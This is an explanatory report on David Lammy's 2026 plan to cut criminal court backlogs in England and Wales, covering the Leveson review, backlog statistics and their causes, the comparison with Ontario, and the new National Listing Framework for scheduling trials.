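# David Lammy's February 2026 plan to use AI to cut court backlogs in England and Wales

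## What did David Lammy announce in February 2026?

On 24 February 2026 David Lammy, then the United Kingdom's Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, set out a plan to reduce the backlog of criminal cases in England and Wales. It combined more money for the courts, fewer jury trials, artificial intelligence (AI) and many practical changes to how courts run. Lammy presented it at the Microsoft AI Tour, a technology conference at London's ExCeL centre that drew about 6,000 people, according to Microsoft (2026). Trade press reports such as Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* led with the technology, though most of the measures didn't involve AI.

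### The courts and who controls them

All criminal cases in England and Wales start in a magistrates' court, and most end there. Either magistrates, who are trained volunteers, or a professional district judge decides these cases without a jury. More serious cases go on to the Crown Court, where a jury usually decides whether the defendant is guilty and a judge passes sentence. Lammy was worried about the Crown Court's backlog, which stood at almost 80,000 cases.

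The Ministry of Justice (MoJ) sets policy and holds the budget. Its agency, His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), runs the buildings and employs the court staff. The Justice Secretary heads the ministry and also holds the much older office of Lord Chancellor. The ministry's page *Lord Chancellor and Secretary of State for Justice* lists the department's strategy and resources, and judges' pay and pensions, among the duties of the role. The Lord Chancellor also swears an oath that no other minister takes, as the legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg explains in *Just for show?* The oath includes promises to defend the independence of judges and to see that the courts have the resources they need.

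Judges are headed by the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, and do not answer to the ministry. Much of Lammy's plan depended on decisions that judges control. They are responsible for listing, which means deciding when, where and before which judge a case is heard, so a minister can buy scheduling software for the courts but cannot order a judge to follow it. Judges also decide how a hearing takes place, including whether people may attend by video.

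### The review behind the plan

Most of the ideas came from the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts, which the government commissioned from Sir Brian (now Lord) Leveson, a retired senior judge. Part I, published in July 2025, covered changes to court structure, including who should get a jury. Part II, on efficiency, followed in February 2026, weeks before the speech.

The argument linking the two parts is that no single remedy is big enough. In the overview to the *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, Leveson concluded that more money would not clear the backlog fast enough, if at all, and that efficiency measures could not even keep up with new cases. Leveson said the courts needed money, structural reform and efficiency together, but even then wrote, "I do not feel able to guarantee success".

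The review could only make recommendations. Some needed an Act of Parliament, while others were for ministers or judges to act on. Lammy had responded to part of the review on 2 December 2025 by announcing legislation. Defendants in many mid-level cases can insist on a jury. Leveson recommended ending that right for low-level offences, but Lammy went further and proposed ending it altogether.

### The speech and the written statement

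The government published Lammy's speech as *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, with the party-political passages removed. On the same day, Lammy made a written statement to MPs, *Court Modernisation* (UK Parliament, 2026, HCWS1356).

In the best-known line of the speech, Lammy said, "We inherited a justice system on the point of collapse in every arena." The claim covered prisons as well as courts, and it blamed the Conservatives, who had left office some nineteen months earlier. Before that line, Lammy said officials would have shown Conservative ministers "doom graphs" of prisons about to overflow, and similar graphs for the courts. Victims were waiting more than 250 days on average, and 423 days in rape cases. Lammy used almost the same words to Parliament, saying "on the brink of collapse".

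Leveson had no party case to make, but his assessment was almost as severe. He reported that the worst-affected courts were setting trial dates as late as 2030. However, he described a decline over many years, caused mainly by chronic underfunding. The evidence fits a serious, steady slowdown better than a system about to stop working.

Lammy grouped the remedies under investment, reform and modernisation, which closely follow Leveson's three headings. He mentioned the AI tools already being tested before he introduced these groups, but they belong under modernisation.

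| Heading | Measure | Position on 24 February 2026 | Depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | No cap on Crown Court sitting days (one judge in one courtroom for one day) in 2026/27 | New | Ministers, in agreement with senior judges |
| Investment | £2.78 billion for courts and tribunals in 2026/27, with funding agreed for three years | New | Ministers |
| Investment | A recruitment campaign to reach 21,000 magistrates by 2029 | New funding | Finding enough volunteers |
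| Investment | 14,000 more prison places | Under way, with 2,900 open | Ministers |
| Reform | Judge-only trials where the likely sentence is three years or less, and more cases kept in magistrates' courts | Public since December 2025, with a bill to follow | Parliament |
| Reform | Sound recording in every magistrates' court | Planned | The wider court reforms |
| Reform | Free copies of the judge's sentencing remarks for Crown Court victims | In an Act already, but not yet in operation | Ministers and HMCTS |
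| Reform | Filming of more judges as they pass sentence | Under discussion | The Lady Chief Justice |
| Modernisation | J-AI, an AI assistant for listing | New | Judges |
| Modernisation | A National Listing Framework, the first national rules on scheduling | New | The Lady Chief Justice |
| Modernisation | "Blitz courts", which hear many similar cases together | In use in some areas, with London to start in April | Judges |
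| Modernisation | Case co-ordinators, who settle routine matters, in every Crown Court centre | Expansion of a pilot | HMCTS |
| Modernisation | More video hearings | In use, with new equipment and guidance to come | Judges |
| Modernisation | Bus lanes for prison vans, and a London trial of priority at traffic lights | Bus lanes in use in four cities; the London trial new | Councils and Transport for London |
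| Modernisation | AI to transcribe hearings and summarise judgments | On trial | HMCTS and the judges taking part |
| Modernisation | Over £12 million more for the MoJ's Justice AI Unit, plus an academy and fellowships | Existing unit; new money and schemes | Ministers |

Lammy also promised over £50 million to continue digitising the County Court, which hears civil claims. The High Court would get more than £20 million for a new digital system, and companies that make legal technology would get £1.5 million a year.

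Lammy could deliver the money more or less alone, but the jury changes needed a majority in Parliament, and nearly everything that affected the daily running of a courtroom needed judges' consent. Lammy acknowledged this repeatedly. Blitz courts, for instance, would run at judges' discretion, and the Lady Chief Justice, not the ministry, would publish the listing rules.

### Where the documents disagree

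The accounts differ most on whether pilots of the J-AI assistant had begun. In the speech Lammy said "we will pilot" it, and the Ministry of Justice's *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system* (2026), a press release of the same day, also put the pilot in the future. Yet Lammy told Parliament that pilots had already begun at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts. The parliamentary statement is safer to rely on because it is more specific and more formal. Perhaps early testing had started and a fuller pilot was still to come, but none of the three documents explains the discrepancy.

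The descriptions of the tool also differ. Lammy told the conference at ExCeL that J-AI would help judges by flagging stuck cases, estimating how long each case needs and finding room for extra ones. MPs heard a narrower account, in which the tools would give listing officers, the court staff who schedule cases, better information about how long cases are likely to take. Lammy also told the conference that courts now do their listing on "basic spreadsheets", while the statement and the press release both refer to pen and paper. The difference matters a little, because it is easier to improve on paper than on spreadsheets.

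The written statement was also more cautious about AI in general. In it, Lammy told MPs that the government supported Leveson's recommendation of a national approach to listing and agreed with the one on case co-ordinators. On the two recommendations about AI in scheduling, he said only that "we are exploring" the possibilities. The listing tool is the only AI the statement names. Transcription, summaries of judgments, the Justice AI Unit and the academy appear either in the speech alone or in both the speech and the press release. The ministry's press officers added the use of AI to anonymise court material, which is in neither the speech nor the written statement.

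Some of the other differences between the speech and the statement look like loose drafting. According to the speech, victims would get free sentencing remarks once the ministry had implemented the new Sentencing Act, but according to the statement, the government had already "extended" the right to them. The yearly trade surplus in legal services is £8.9 billion in one text and £7.4 billion in the other.

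### The comparison with Ontario

Lammy began and ended the speech with the Ontario Court of Justice's courthouse in Toronto. He had visited it by 12 January 2026, when Nation.Cymru's *Lammy defends plan to restrict jury trials* (2026) mentioned the trip. He described a large, modern building, paperless by design, where judges sitting without juries delivered "quick and fair justice" in summary (less serious) cases and some more serious ones. "It's efficient. Orderly. And above all, it works," he said. He added that walking through it had felt like visiting from another time.

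Lammy was right about the Toronto courthouse. The journalist John Hyde toured it and came away envious. It opened in 2023 with 63 courtrooms on 17 floors, replaced six older courthouses and cost around £518 million. By Hyde's figures, London's new flagship court will cost £600 million and have 18 courtrooms. Leveson found a £1.3 billion backlog of court repairs in England and Wales. Lammy was therefore largely admiring the result of capital spending, and nothing in the description involved AI.

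The claim that the system works is harder to support. Canada has had fixed limits on trial delay since 2016, when its Supreme Court decided *R. v. Jordan*. According to the court's *Case in Brief*, a trial in a provincial court, such as the Ontario Court of Justice, must finish within 18 months of the charge. The limit in higher courts is generally 30 months. A longer delay counts as unreasonable unless prosecutors can justify it, and a judge can "stay" the case, which ends it without a verdict.

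Ontario has struggled to stay within those limits. In *Criminal court case indicators related to the Jordan timelines, 2016/2017 to 2023/2024* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada reported that the median criminal case in the province took 229 days in 2023/24, down from 250 in 2022/23 but up 52 per cent from 151 in 2016/17. About 12 per cent of Ontario cases, or 13,216, had run long enough to be at risk of breaching the limit, compared with 9 per cent across Canada. Of those 13,216 cases, 48 per cent ended in a stay or a withdrawal.

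These figures are rough indicators because they cover all of Ontario's adult criminal courts, not just the one Lammy visited, and measure time from the first court appearance instead of the charge. They also don't show why cases ended, so they don't establish that delay ended all 6,402 stayed or withdrawn cases. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Ontario Court of Justice figures in CTV News' *A matter of public safety* show that prosecutors withdrew about 39,000 charges for crimes against the person before trial in 2025, compared with 19,000 in 2015. Total charges of that kind rose from about 57,000 to 80,000, so the share withdrawn went from a third to nearly half. Lesley Pasquino of the Ontario Crown Attorneys' Association, which represents the province's prosecutors, blamed limited resources and the large volume of electronic evidence, which Lammy had also complained about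 in England.

Not everyone who works in Ontario's courts would call them "efficient" and "orderly". The Ottawa defence lawyer Michael Spratt, in *Ontario's Courts Are Drowning in Bureaucracy* (2025), described a court taking nearly two hours one morning to set three trial dates and two plea dates. The problem is national, too. Schmitz (2026), in *Top judge backs Jordan juggernaut*, reported that the *Jordan* limits had led to the dismissal of thousands of cases, and quoted Canada's Chief Justice, Richard Wagner, as saying that "one stay of proceedings is too many."

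One point in Lammy's favour is that a hard limit forces a court to plan. The Ontario Court of Justice has a standing instruction, *Jordan-Compliant Trial Scheduling* (2023), which is meant to ensure that it offers trial dates within the limit. England and Wales has no such limit on the length of a whole case, so a trial date can end up in 2030. Ontario's limit spares defendants and victims that kind of wait, but it also means that some cases never reach a verdict.

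Trials without juries seem to be shorter in Canada, and two critics of Lammy's jury plans, Sandra Kimberg and the barrister and academic Laura Hoyano, accept this. Their *Canadian justice 101* puts the usual estimated length of a judge-alone trial in Ontario at around half that of a jury trial of the same case, or less, not counting the time the judge needs to write the judgment. There is no jury to select or instruct, and the judge can hear disputes about whether evidence is admissible as part of the trial itself.

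They object that Lammy's proposal would take the choice of a jury away from defendants. When Canadian prosecutors bring a charge by indictment, the procedure for more serious offences, the defendant decides whether to have a jury, and neither the prosecution nor the court can overrule that decision. Under Lammy's proposal, a judge's prediction of the likely sentence would decide it. Leveson had recommended something closer to the Canadian model for the cases that would keep their juries, by letting defendants opt for a judge alone, and cited Canada in support, but the government rejected that recommendation. Ontario is decent evidence that judges sitting alone complete trials faster, but poor evidence that a system built on such trials keeps up with its caseload. It also cannot show how defendants would respond to losing a choice that Canadians still have.

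### Who is responsible now

Lammy left office before he could carry out the plan. He became Justice Secretary on 5 September 2025, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Rt Hon. David Lammy sworn in as the new Lord Chancellor* (2025), and lost the post on 20 July 2026, the day Andy Burnham replaced Sir Keir Starmer as prime minister. The Law Society Gazette called Lammy a Starmer loyalist whose departure had been expected. In all, ten ministers left the cabinet, according to Global Legal Post's *New UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham rings changes*.

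Lammy explained his dismissal by saying that "a new prime minister is entitled to build his own team". The jury plans may have played a part. In May, Karl Turner, a Labour MP and leading rebel on the issue, told the Commons that Burnham opposed the plans, the Law Society Gazette reported. But Burnham has not publicly linked the dismissal to them, and the change of prime minister is enough to explain it.

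Alex Norris, previously the minister for border security and asylum, took over the same day and swore the oath of office before the King on 21 July (Privy Council, 2026). A former trade union organiser, Norris is the fifth Lord Chancellor without a legal background, according to Legal Futures' *Norris takes over as Lord Chancellor as Reeves becomes AG*. Sarah Sackman, who had argued for the jury changes alongside Lammy, remained a justice minister. Norris still held the office in late 2026, so he was responsible for what the ministry did with Lammy's promises.

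## Why did the Crown Court backlog double?

The Crown Court's backlog is the number of cases it has received but not yet completed, so it grows when more cases arrive than the court completes. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026), the court received 29,482 cases and completed 28,812 in the last quarter of 2025, a difference of 670. The backlog rose by 757 in that quarter, from 79,446 to 80,203. The two increases differ because the ministry counts the live cases on its system on the last day of each quarter and does not calculate the backlog from arrivals and completions.

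Even a small gap between the number of cases the Crown Court receives and the number it completes can quickly enlarge the backlog. In 2025 the court completed 95 cases for every 100 it received, and the backlog grew by almost 6,000.

Some of the backlog is work in progress. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, pointed out in *Reducing the backlog in the Crown Court* (2024) that the ministry has never worked out how many open cases the Crown Court would have if it were running well. Nobody can therefore say exactly how many of the cases are late.

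### How the numbers moved

The yearly figures below come from the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). A cracked trial does not go ahead and needs no new date, usually because the defendant pleads guilty late or the prosecution drops the charge. An ineffective trial does not go ahead on the scheduled day and needs a new date.

| Year | Cases received | Cases completed | Backlog at year end | Cracked trials | Ineffective trials |
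|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 112,020 | 120,135 | 43,170 | 34% | 15% |
| 2017 | 109,397 | 113,039 | 39,082 | 34% | 15% |
| 2018 | 98,130 | 103,618 | 33,188 | 35% | 14% |
| 2019 | 102,487 | 97,373 | 38,341 | 34% | 16% |
| 2020 | 95,549 | 76,572 | 57,378 | 28% | 21% |
| 2021 | 95,594 | 93,399 | 59,008 | 29% | 23% |
| 2022 | 94,798 | 90,124 | 63,142 | 25% | 36% |
| 2023 | 107,417 | 102,149 | 67,599 | 30% | 27% |
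| 2024 | 121,659 | 114,237 | 74,472 | 31% | 25% |
| 2025 | 120,693 | 114,490 | 80,462 | 31% | 25% |

Lammy's figure of "almost 80,000" was the September 2025 count from the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025), the latest available when he spoke. The backlog had already passed 80,000 by the end of December, but the ministry did not publish the December figure until 26 March 2026.

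Since then the backlog has almost stopped growing. On current figures, it rose by just 367 cases in the first half of 2026, from 80,462 in December to 80,829 on 30 June (published on 24 September). The first published counts showed a slight fall in the first quarter, from 80,098 in December to 80,061 in March, according to Solicitors Journal's *Court backlog figures show ongoing challenges*. In the Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026), barristers welcomed this as the first quarterly fall since 2023. But the ministry often revises its counts, as it did December's, so a change of a few dozen cases means little.

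The magistrates' courts have far more open cases than the Crown Court, though most are much smaller. They had 380,230 on 30 June 2026, up from 223,577 at the end of 2019. About half of their backlog is usually minor cases that a single magistrate can decide on paper. At the end of 2025 they had about three months' work waiting, compared with about eight months' in the Crown Court. The plan would send the magistrates' courts more work, but they are falling behind too. In the first quarter of 2026 they received 386,056 cases and completed 380,082, according to the Bar Council's *New court stats cast serious doubts over plans to cut jury trials*.

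The length of the wait matters more to the people involved than the number of cases. At the end of 2025, 21,002 Crown Court cases had been open for a year or more. That was over a quarter of the backlog and 27 per cent more than a year earlier. Over 6,000 cases had waited at least two years, about 1,200 of them sex-related, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court reform impacts factsheet*. Defendants who plead not guilty and go before a jury now wait a median of 48.9 weeks from the case reaching the Crown Court to the main hearing, up from 27.1 weeks in late 2019.

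The backlog of rape cases, for which Lammy gave an average wait of 423 days in his speech, has grown especially fast. The National Audit Office found that the number of adult rape cases in the backlog rose from 624 at the end of 2019 to 2,786 at the end of 2023. Part of that rise was intended, because a 2021 government review led to more rape cases reaching court. The Crown Court received 1,280 rape cases in the last quarter of 2025, 18 per cent more than a year before. In September 2026 the government promised to give these cases priority (Ministry of Justice, *Specialist rape courts rolled out across the country*, 2026). Other cases will wait longer as a result unless capacity also grows.

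### The cap, the pandemic and the strike

The backlog began growing before Covid. To save money, ministers had capped sitting days, the days on which judges are paid to hear cases. These fell from 107,863 in 2016-17 to 81,899 in 2019-20, according to the BBC's *How did the courts backlog get so bad?*, leaving some courtrooms idle. The government had also closed eight Crown Court centres by 2022. The cuts made some sense at first, because fewer new cases were arriving and the backlog was shrinking. Then in 2019 the number of new cases rose while the number completed kept falling, and the backlog grew by about 5,000 in a year.

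The backlog grew fastest during the pandemic. In 2020 trials listed fell from 24,276 to 10,593, while new cases fell by only 7 per cent. The backlog grew by 19,037, about 45 per cent of the total increase between the end of 2019 and June 2026. The rest came later, but some of that was also a delayed effect of the pandemic, because courts had dealt with simpler cases first and left the slower ones until later.

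Criminal defence barristers took industrial action over legal aid fees from April to October 2022. The ministry told the National Audit Office that the action added around 7,500 cases to the backlog. The estimate comes from one side of the dispute, but the timing supports it. The backlog had been falling since the summer of 2021, and the share of ineffective trials jumped to 36 per cent in 2022.

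Judges have since sat for more days than before the cuts, reaching a record 110,647 in 2025-26, according to HMCTS's *Criminal courts building on progress rising to the challenge* (2026). A shortage of sitting days helped start the problem, but it cannot by itself explain why the backlog kept growing.

### Fewer cases completed per day

*Productivity in the Crown Court* (Domínguez, Tomlinson and Zaranko, 2025), a report for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, measures how many cases the court completed per sitting day. The figure fell from 1.16 in 2019-20 to 0.90 in 2022-23, then rose to 1.05 in the last nine months of 2024. If the court had maintained its 2019-20 rate from 2021 to 2024, it could have completed 78,000 more cases, in theory enough to clear the entire backlog.

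Cases had become harder, but this explained only around a third of the 78,000 missing completions. Violent and sexual offences made up 33 per cent of the backlog in 2019 and about 46 per cent in 2024. To allow for this change, Domínguez and colleagues weighted each type of offence by its average hearing time before the pandemic, so that a sexual offence counted as 2.6 average cases. On this measure, the average completed case counted for about 9 per cent more in 2024 than in 2019.

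Judges also heard cases for fewer hours per sitting day. The average fell from 3.9 hours in 2019-20 to 2.9 in 2022-23, then rose to 3.3 in 2024-25.

A shortage of lawyers is one likely cause. The number of barristers doing publicly funded criminal work fell by 10 per cent between 2016-17 and 2021-22, and the number of duty solicitors, who provide criminal legal aid, fell by a quarter between 2017 and 2023. The number of trials that did not go ahead on the day because an advocate was missing or busy in another trial rose from 71 in 2019 to 1,436 in 2023, and was 1,135 in 2024, when there was no strike. The shortage of judges seems to have eased. Ministry officials say that judge numbers no longer limit the courts, after the government recruited more part-time judges and raised the retirement age from 70 to 75.

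The effect of digital evidence on the backlog is harder to assess. Leveson said that phone records and other digital material, along with legal safeguards added over decades, had made cases take longer to prepare and present. But average hearing times for each type of offence have been fairly steady since 2016, apart from the pandemic period. The extra work may come before trial instead. The number of trials postponed because the prosecution was not ready rose from 311 in 2019 to 714 in 2024, though inexperienced police officers could also explain some of the increase.

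### More cases arriving

By the end of 2024, after allowing for heavier cases, productivity was back to around its pre-pandemic level. The backlog kept growing because the number of new cases rose by 28 per cent, from 94,798 in 2022 to 121,659 in 2024.

Policing is part of the reason. Leveson described how governments cut police numbers, which reduced the courts' work, and then increased them again, after which prosecutions rose substantially. Prosecutions for indictable offences, the kind that can go to the Crown Court, rose by 9 per cent in 2025 to their highest level since 2016, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Justice Statistics quarterly* (2026). This is consistent with more arrests adding to the backlog, but prosecutions also depend on how many suspects the authorities decide to charge.

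The Crown Court is receiving a high number of cases, but it has handled similar numbers before. In 2016 it completed 120,135 cases, almost as many as it received in 2025. If it had completed cases at the 2019-20 rate per sitting day, it would have finished about 128,000 in 2025-26, enough to start reducing the backlog. If cases still involve 9 per cent more work, that total falls to about 118,000, slightly fewer than arrived in 2025. This rough calculation suggests that returning to the 2019-20 rate would roughly stop the backlog from growing but would not clear it.

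### Late pleas and failed trials

A case with a guilty plea takes less than two hours of hearing time on average, and one with a not guilty plea takes about 20. Guilty pleas also came later, with the share entered at the first hearing falling from half in 2019 to 39 per cent in 2023. The backlog itself probably encourages this, because a defendant whose trial is years away has less reason to admit guilt now. Leveson warned that some defendants hope witnesses will give up.

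Cracked trials, which are often caused by late pleas, fell slightly from 34 per cent of trials in 2019, before the pandemic, to 31 per cent in 2025. But ineffective trials rose from 16 to 25 per cent over the same period and were still at 25 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

The most common reason trials don't go ahead as planned is that courts run out of time, either because an earlier case overruns or because of over-listing, which means booking more trials than a court can hear in the expectation that some will fall through. These problems stopped 947 trials in 2019 and 1,881 in 2024. Many of the other trials were stopped because defendants were absent or lawyers were unprepared, and a few because prison vans were late.

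Ineffective trials waste a lot of people's time, but they explain little of the backlog. Domínguez and colleagues made the extreme assumption that every ineffective trial meant the court completed one fewer case, and still found only a modest effect outside the 2022 strike. They concluded that ineffective trials were mainly a symptom of strain on the court.

### Which explanation fits best?

Lammy emphasised the failures Labour had inherited and changes in the world such as the growth of digital evidence. In arguing for limits on jury trials, he told MPs that backlogs would keep rising even with record investment. In her foreword to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026), the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, accepted that Covid had caused a sharp increase, but called "sustained underinvestment" over many years the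 most significant factor.

Leveson's explanation overlaps with both. Like Carr, he blamed underfunding most, noting that the ministry's day-to-day spending in 2025/26 would be 14 per cent lower in real terms than in 2007/08. He ranked growing complexity second and treated Covid and the strike as having worsened an existing problem.

Lammy was right that Labour inherited most of the damage. More than two thirds of the increase since 2019 had happened by the end of 2023, before Labour took office. But underfunding better explains why the courts coped so badly. It was a common factor in the idle courtrooms, the loss of lawyers and the strike over fees, and it left the system with little spare capacity when Covid arrived. Judges have an interest in better-funded courts, but Leveson and the spending figures support Carr's view. Even so, money alone might not fix the problem quickly now.

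### Which causes could software reach?

Software is most likely to help where courts lack information or schedule badly. Better estimates of trial length could reduce over-listing and overruns, and shared diaries could stop courts from booking the same barrister twice. Together these problems accounted for 2,258 ineffective trials in 2024, or 29 per cent of the total. If software had prevented all of them, and each trial saved had meant one more completed case, the Crown Court would have completed about 2 per cent more cases that year. The real gain would be smaller, because courts hear many postponed trials soon afterwards, and some over-listing is a sensible way to avoid empty courtrooms.

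Software could also show earlier which cases are not ready for trial, though someone would still have to do the missing work. For digital evidence, Leveson recommended using AI to summarise the lists of material that prosecutors hold but do not plan to use. Scheduling tools can do little to change the number of cases the police and prosecutors bring, the growing share of violent and sexual offences, or the shortage of criminal lawyers. Those depend on charging decisions, legal aid fees and years of training.

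## How do courts decide when a case is heard?

Software might reduce the overbooking, overruns and diary clashes that arise in listing. In an invented example, a man in custody denies wounding someone in a fight outside a pub. Two passers-by saw the fight, and the lawyers expect the trial to last three days.

### From the first hearing to a trial date

The magistrates' court sends the case to the Crown Court, where the first main hearing is the plea and trial preparation hearing. If the man pleaded guilty there, the judge could sentence him immediately, or usually within four weeks if the judge wanted a standard pre-sentence report. He pleads not guilty, so the judge has to plan a trial.

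Since 1 October 2026 the judge has had to give each such case a priority tier, choose between a fixed and a flexible trial date, and consider reserving it for a particular judge. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Guidance on Listing Decisions at the Plea and Trial Preparation Hearing* (2026), the judge should also test the lawyers' estimate of the trial's length where appropriate, and nobody should round the estimate to fit a gap in the diary.

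The listing officer then looks for a slot. Most Crown Court judges could try this case, but below High Court level only specially authorised judges can try murders or sexual offences. The courtroom needs the right security and equipment. The passers-by, the police, the barristers and any interpreter or intermediary (a specialist who helps a vulnerable person communicate) must all be free in the same week. Because the man is in custody, the court must also try to hold the trial within his custody time limit, the legal limit on how long he can be held before trial, though a judge can extend it.

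These needs often conflict. The only courtroom available before the time limit expires may be free in a week when the man's barrister is busy elsewhere. The Criminal Bar Association (2026), in its response to a consultation on listing, complained that courts gave barristers' availability too little weight, and sometimes none, especially in cases with custody time limits. It wanted listing officers and barristers' clerks, who manage barristers' diaries, to identify possible dates before the first hearing.

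Listing officers have little power to settle such conflicts. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Listing Officers and HMCTS Staff* (2026), they cannot choose a case's tier, change a judge's confirmed estimate to fit the diary, or move one trial to make room for a more urgent one. They set out the realistic options, and a judge decides. They can agree a new date with both sides only in circumstances the court's senior judge has defined.

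### Why courts overbook

In 2024 roughly half of Crown Court trials cracked, or were ineffective for reasons other than a shortage of court time.

Suppose every trial has an even chance of going ahead. A court that books one trial per courtroom will leave the room empty half the time. If it books two, the room is empty only a quarter of the time, but for another quarter both trials are ready and one must wait. If four trials share two rooms, each room is empty about 19 per cent of the time, and the chance that any one trial is ready but has no room falls from 12.5 to about 9 per cent. Real trials last for days and courts hear about some guilty pleas in advance, so the true odds differ, but booking more trials per room still leaves fewer rooms empty and sends home more witnesses who had prepared to give evidence.

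Courts developed several ways to overbook. A "floater" usually had a date but no courtroom, and started when one became free. A "backer" usually waited behind another trial in the same room. A case in a "warned list" had only a period, often a week or two, in which the court might call it. A "fixture" had a firm date.

### Why judges control listing, and why courts differ

The timing of a trial affects its fairness. Witnesses forget things during a delay, and a defendant who is later acquitted may spend longer in custody. The state brings most prosecutions, so a minister who could decide which trials went first would have influence over cases in which the state was a party. A manual from the Judiciary of England and Wales (2005) described listing, the scheduling of cases, as "a judicial responsibility and function", and the 2026 rules use the same words.

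The Lady Chief Justice has overall responsibility for listing. She exercises it through the Senior Presiding Judge, who oversees the Presiding Judges of each circuit, or region. A Resident Judge is in charge at each Crown Court centre.

For a long time, Resident Judges set local practice within broad national principles. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Criminal Practice Directions* (2015), courts were to give priority to young defendants and vulnerable witnesses, observe custody time limits, and make "every effort" to avoid delay for defendants on bail. Since every defendant is either in custody or on bail, these principles did little to settle whose case should be heard first.

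In 2024, the man in the pub case would have been given a different kind of trial date in Leicester than in north London. Leicester Crown Court's *Listing Policy* (2024) reserved fixtures for certain cases, including deaths, serious sexual offences and trials of four days or more, and allowed at most four a week. A three-day wounding trial would normally have gone into a one-week warned list. Wood Green Crown Court (2024) gave every trial a date, either as a fixture or as a "fixed floater", and expected most to start that day or, at worst, the next.

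Senior judges had known about these problems for years. Leveson's earlier report, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Review of Efficiency in Criminal Proceedings* (2015), had a section on warned lists, floaters and multiple listing. Some courts tried their own solutions. In *A New Approach to Trial Listing* (2019), Dean and Edmunds, then the Resident Judges at Harrow and Isleworth, planned to abolish warned lists at both courts for a test period of at least 12 to 18 months.

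Bad listing can add years to a case. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal considered a case in which nearly six years had passed between the incident and the first effective trial listing. According to Casemine's commentary on the judgment, *R v PBN & Ors*, listing failures caused the delay, and the court warned of the dangers of two-week warned lists while criminal advocates were scarce. Lammy told MPs in March 2026 that many victims saw the differences between courts as a "postcode lottery" (Hansard, *National Listing Framework*, 2026).

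### What Leveson asked for

In recommendation 92, Leveson asked senior judges to write a national listing framework for the Crown Court, with consistent terms and principles. He wanted it to include a "definitive list" of the factors that determine priority and an "objective weighting" for each. He also wanted it designed so that HMCTS could readily turn it into a digital listing tool.

A weighting scheme would set each case's priority by adding up points. It might, for example, give a case 30 points for a child witness, 20 for a defendant in custody and 2 for each month already waited. Software could then rank every waiting trial across the country by the same method, and anyone could check the sums. But someone would have to decide how many months of waiting should count as much as a child witness, and the points for a child witness would be the same however well the child was coping.

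### The National Listing Framework

The Lady Chief Justice established the listing framework through the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026), published on 6 July. A working group led by Lord Justice Edis developed it, according to Solicitor News' *Judiciary introduces new Criminal Court listing framework to reduce delays* (2026). It has been binding since 1 October and replaces local listing practices. It also covers the magistrates' courts, but its most detailed scheduling rules are for the Crown Court, where practice varied more.

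The guiding principle is that priority depends on the "human impact of delay", meaning the effect of waiting on the people involved and on the fairness of the case. Judges must consider six primary factors:

- the seriousness of the offence
- whether the defendant is in custody
- whether anyone involved is a child, is vulnerable or needs special arrangements
- the likely harm to anyone's safety, wellbeing or recovery
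- the likely harm to the evidence
- anything else that would make delay worse for people

Secondary factors include efficient use of courtrooms and the barrister's availability. If factors conflict, the judge should ordinarily favour whichever reduces the harm from delay. The judge then places the case in one of seven tiers.

| Tier | Main types of case | Usual trial date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A death, or a highly vulnerable person for whom delay would have an exceptional impact | Fixed |
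| 2 | Evidence that depends on ordinary witnesses' memories or could deteriorate; people whom delay would make less able to take part; witnesses from abroad; disputed expert evidence; trials over five days | Fixed |
| 3 | Other cases with ordinary witnesses | Flexible |
| 4 | Mainly police or documentary evidence, or otherwise suitable for a short trial | Flexible |
| 5 | Cases for a High Court judge | Fixed |
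| 6 | Terrorism | Fixed |
| 7 | Economic crime | Fixed |

A fixed date is a specific day on which the court is highly confident of having a judge and courtroom. With a flexible date, the court reasonably expects to fit the trial into a set period. Some courts will name a day but let the start slip within that week, while others will call the case at any time in a period of up to a week. The rules ban the terms "floater" and "backer", but the second approach closely resembles Leicester's one-week warned list. Courts can still overbook, as long as they consider the effect on people whose trials may not start and tell the parties clearly what kind of listing they have.

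The rules also set a timetable for the weeks before a trial:

1. **Four weeks before the trial week**, the court publishes an Advance List of the trials it expects to hear.
2. **During the third week before**, court staff hold a Case Progression Meeting with prosecutors and the Witness Care Unit to check which trials are likely to be ready. Defence lawyers can send information, but they attend only if the court arranges it.
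3. **Two weeks before**, the court publishes a Firm List.
4. **The day before the hearing**, it publishes a draft Daily List, by noon if possible, and a final one by 15:30.

Leveson had recommended holding final review hearings nationally, as Liverpool Crown Court had done in a pilot. The Judiciary of England and Wales responded by pointing to this timetable instead. A staff meeting uses less of judges' time than a hearing, but it can't settle disputes. The judiciary's *Guidance for Practitioners* (2026) requires staff at the meeting to refer anything that needs a judicial decision to a judge.

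If the court runs out of time to start the pub trial, the case must return to a judge, who has to consider giving it higher priority. Staff can't choose a new date on their own. If the trial had a flexible date, it should get a fixed one where practicable.

The framework also makes it easier to move cases to courts with spare capacity, a practice Leveson wanted to become normal. Within a circuit, listing staff can transfer most Tier 3 and Tier 4 cases themselves, but Tier 1 and Tier 2 cases need approval from both courts' Resident Judges. Those judges can also agree most transfers between circuits, but trials for the gravest offences need approval from more senior judges and court managers. Courts can also pool capacity across a region, which should improve the odds in the same way as sharing courtrooms. The disadvantage is longer journeys, which judges and staff must take into account.

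### Does the framework supply the weights?

The framework contains no numerical weights. It meets Leveson's request for common terms and principles, but its list of factors is not definitive, because judges can consider "any other circumstance" that makes delay worse. In their reply to recommendation 92, the judges said they were working with HMCTS on listing tools but did not mention weights.

The tiers are only a rough guide to priority. Their numbers don't form a single ranking, since Tiers 5 to 7 are separate categories for specialist work. A program that sorted cases by tier number would put terrorism trials behind minor cases that rest on police evidence. A case in a higher-priority tier also doesn't automatically displace a trial that already has a date, because a judge must compare the effects of delay in both cases.

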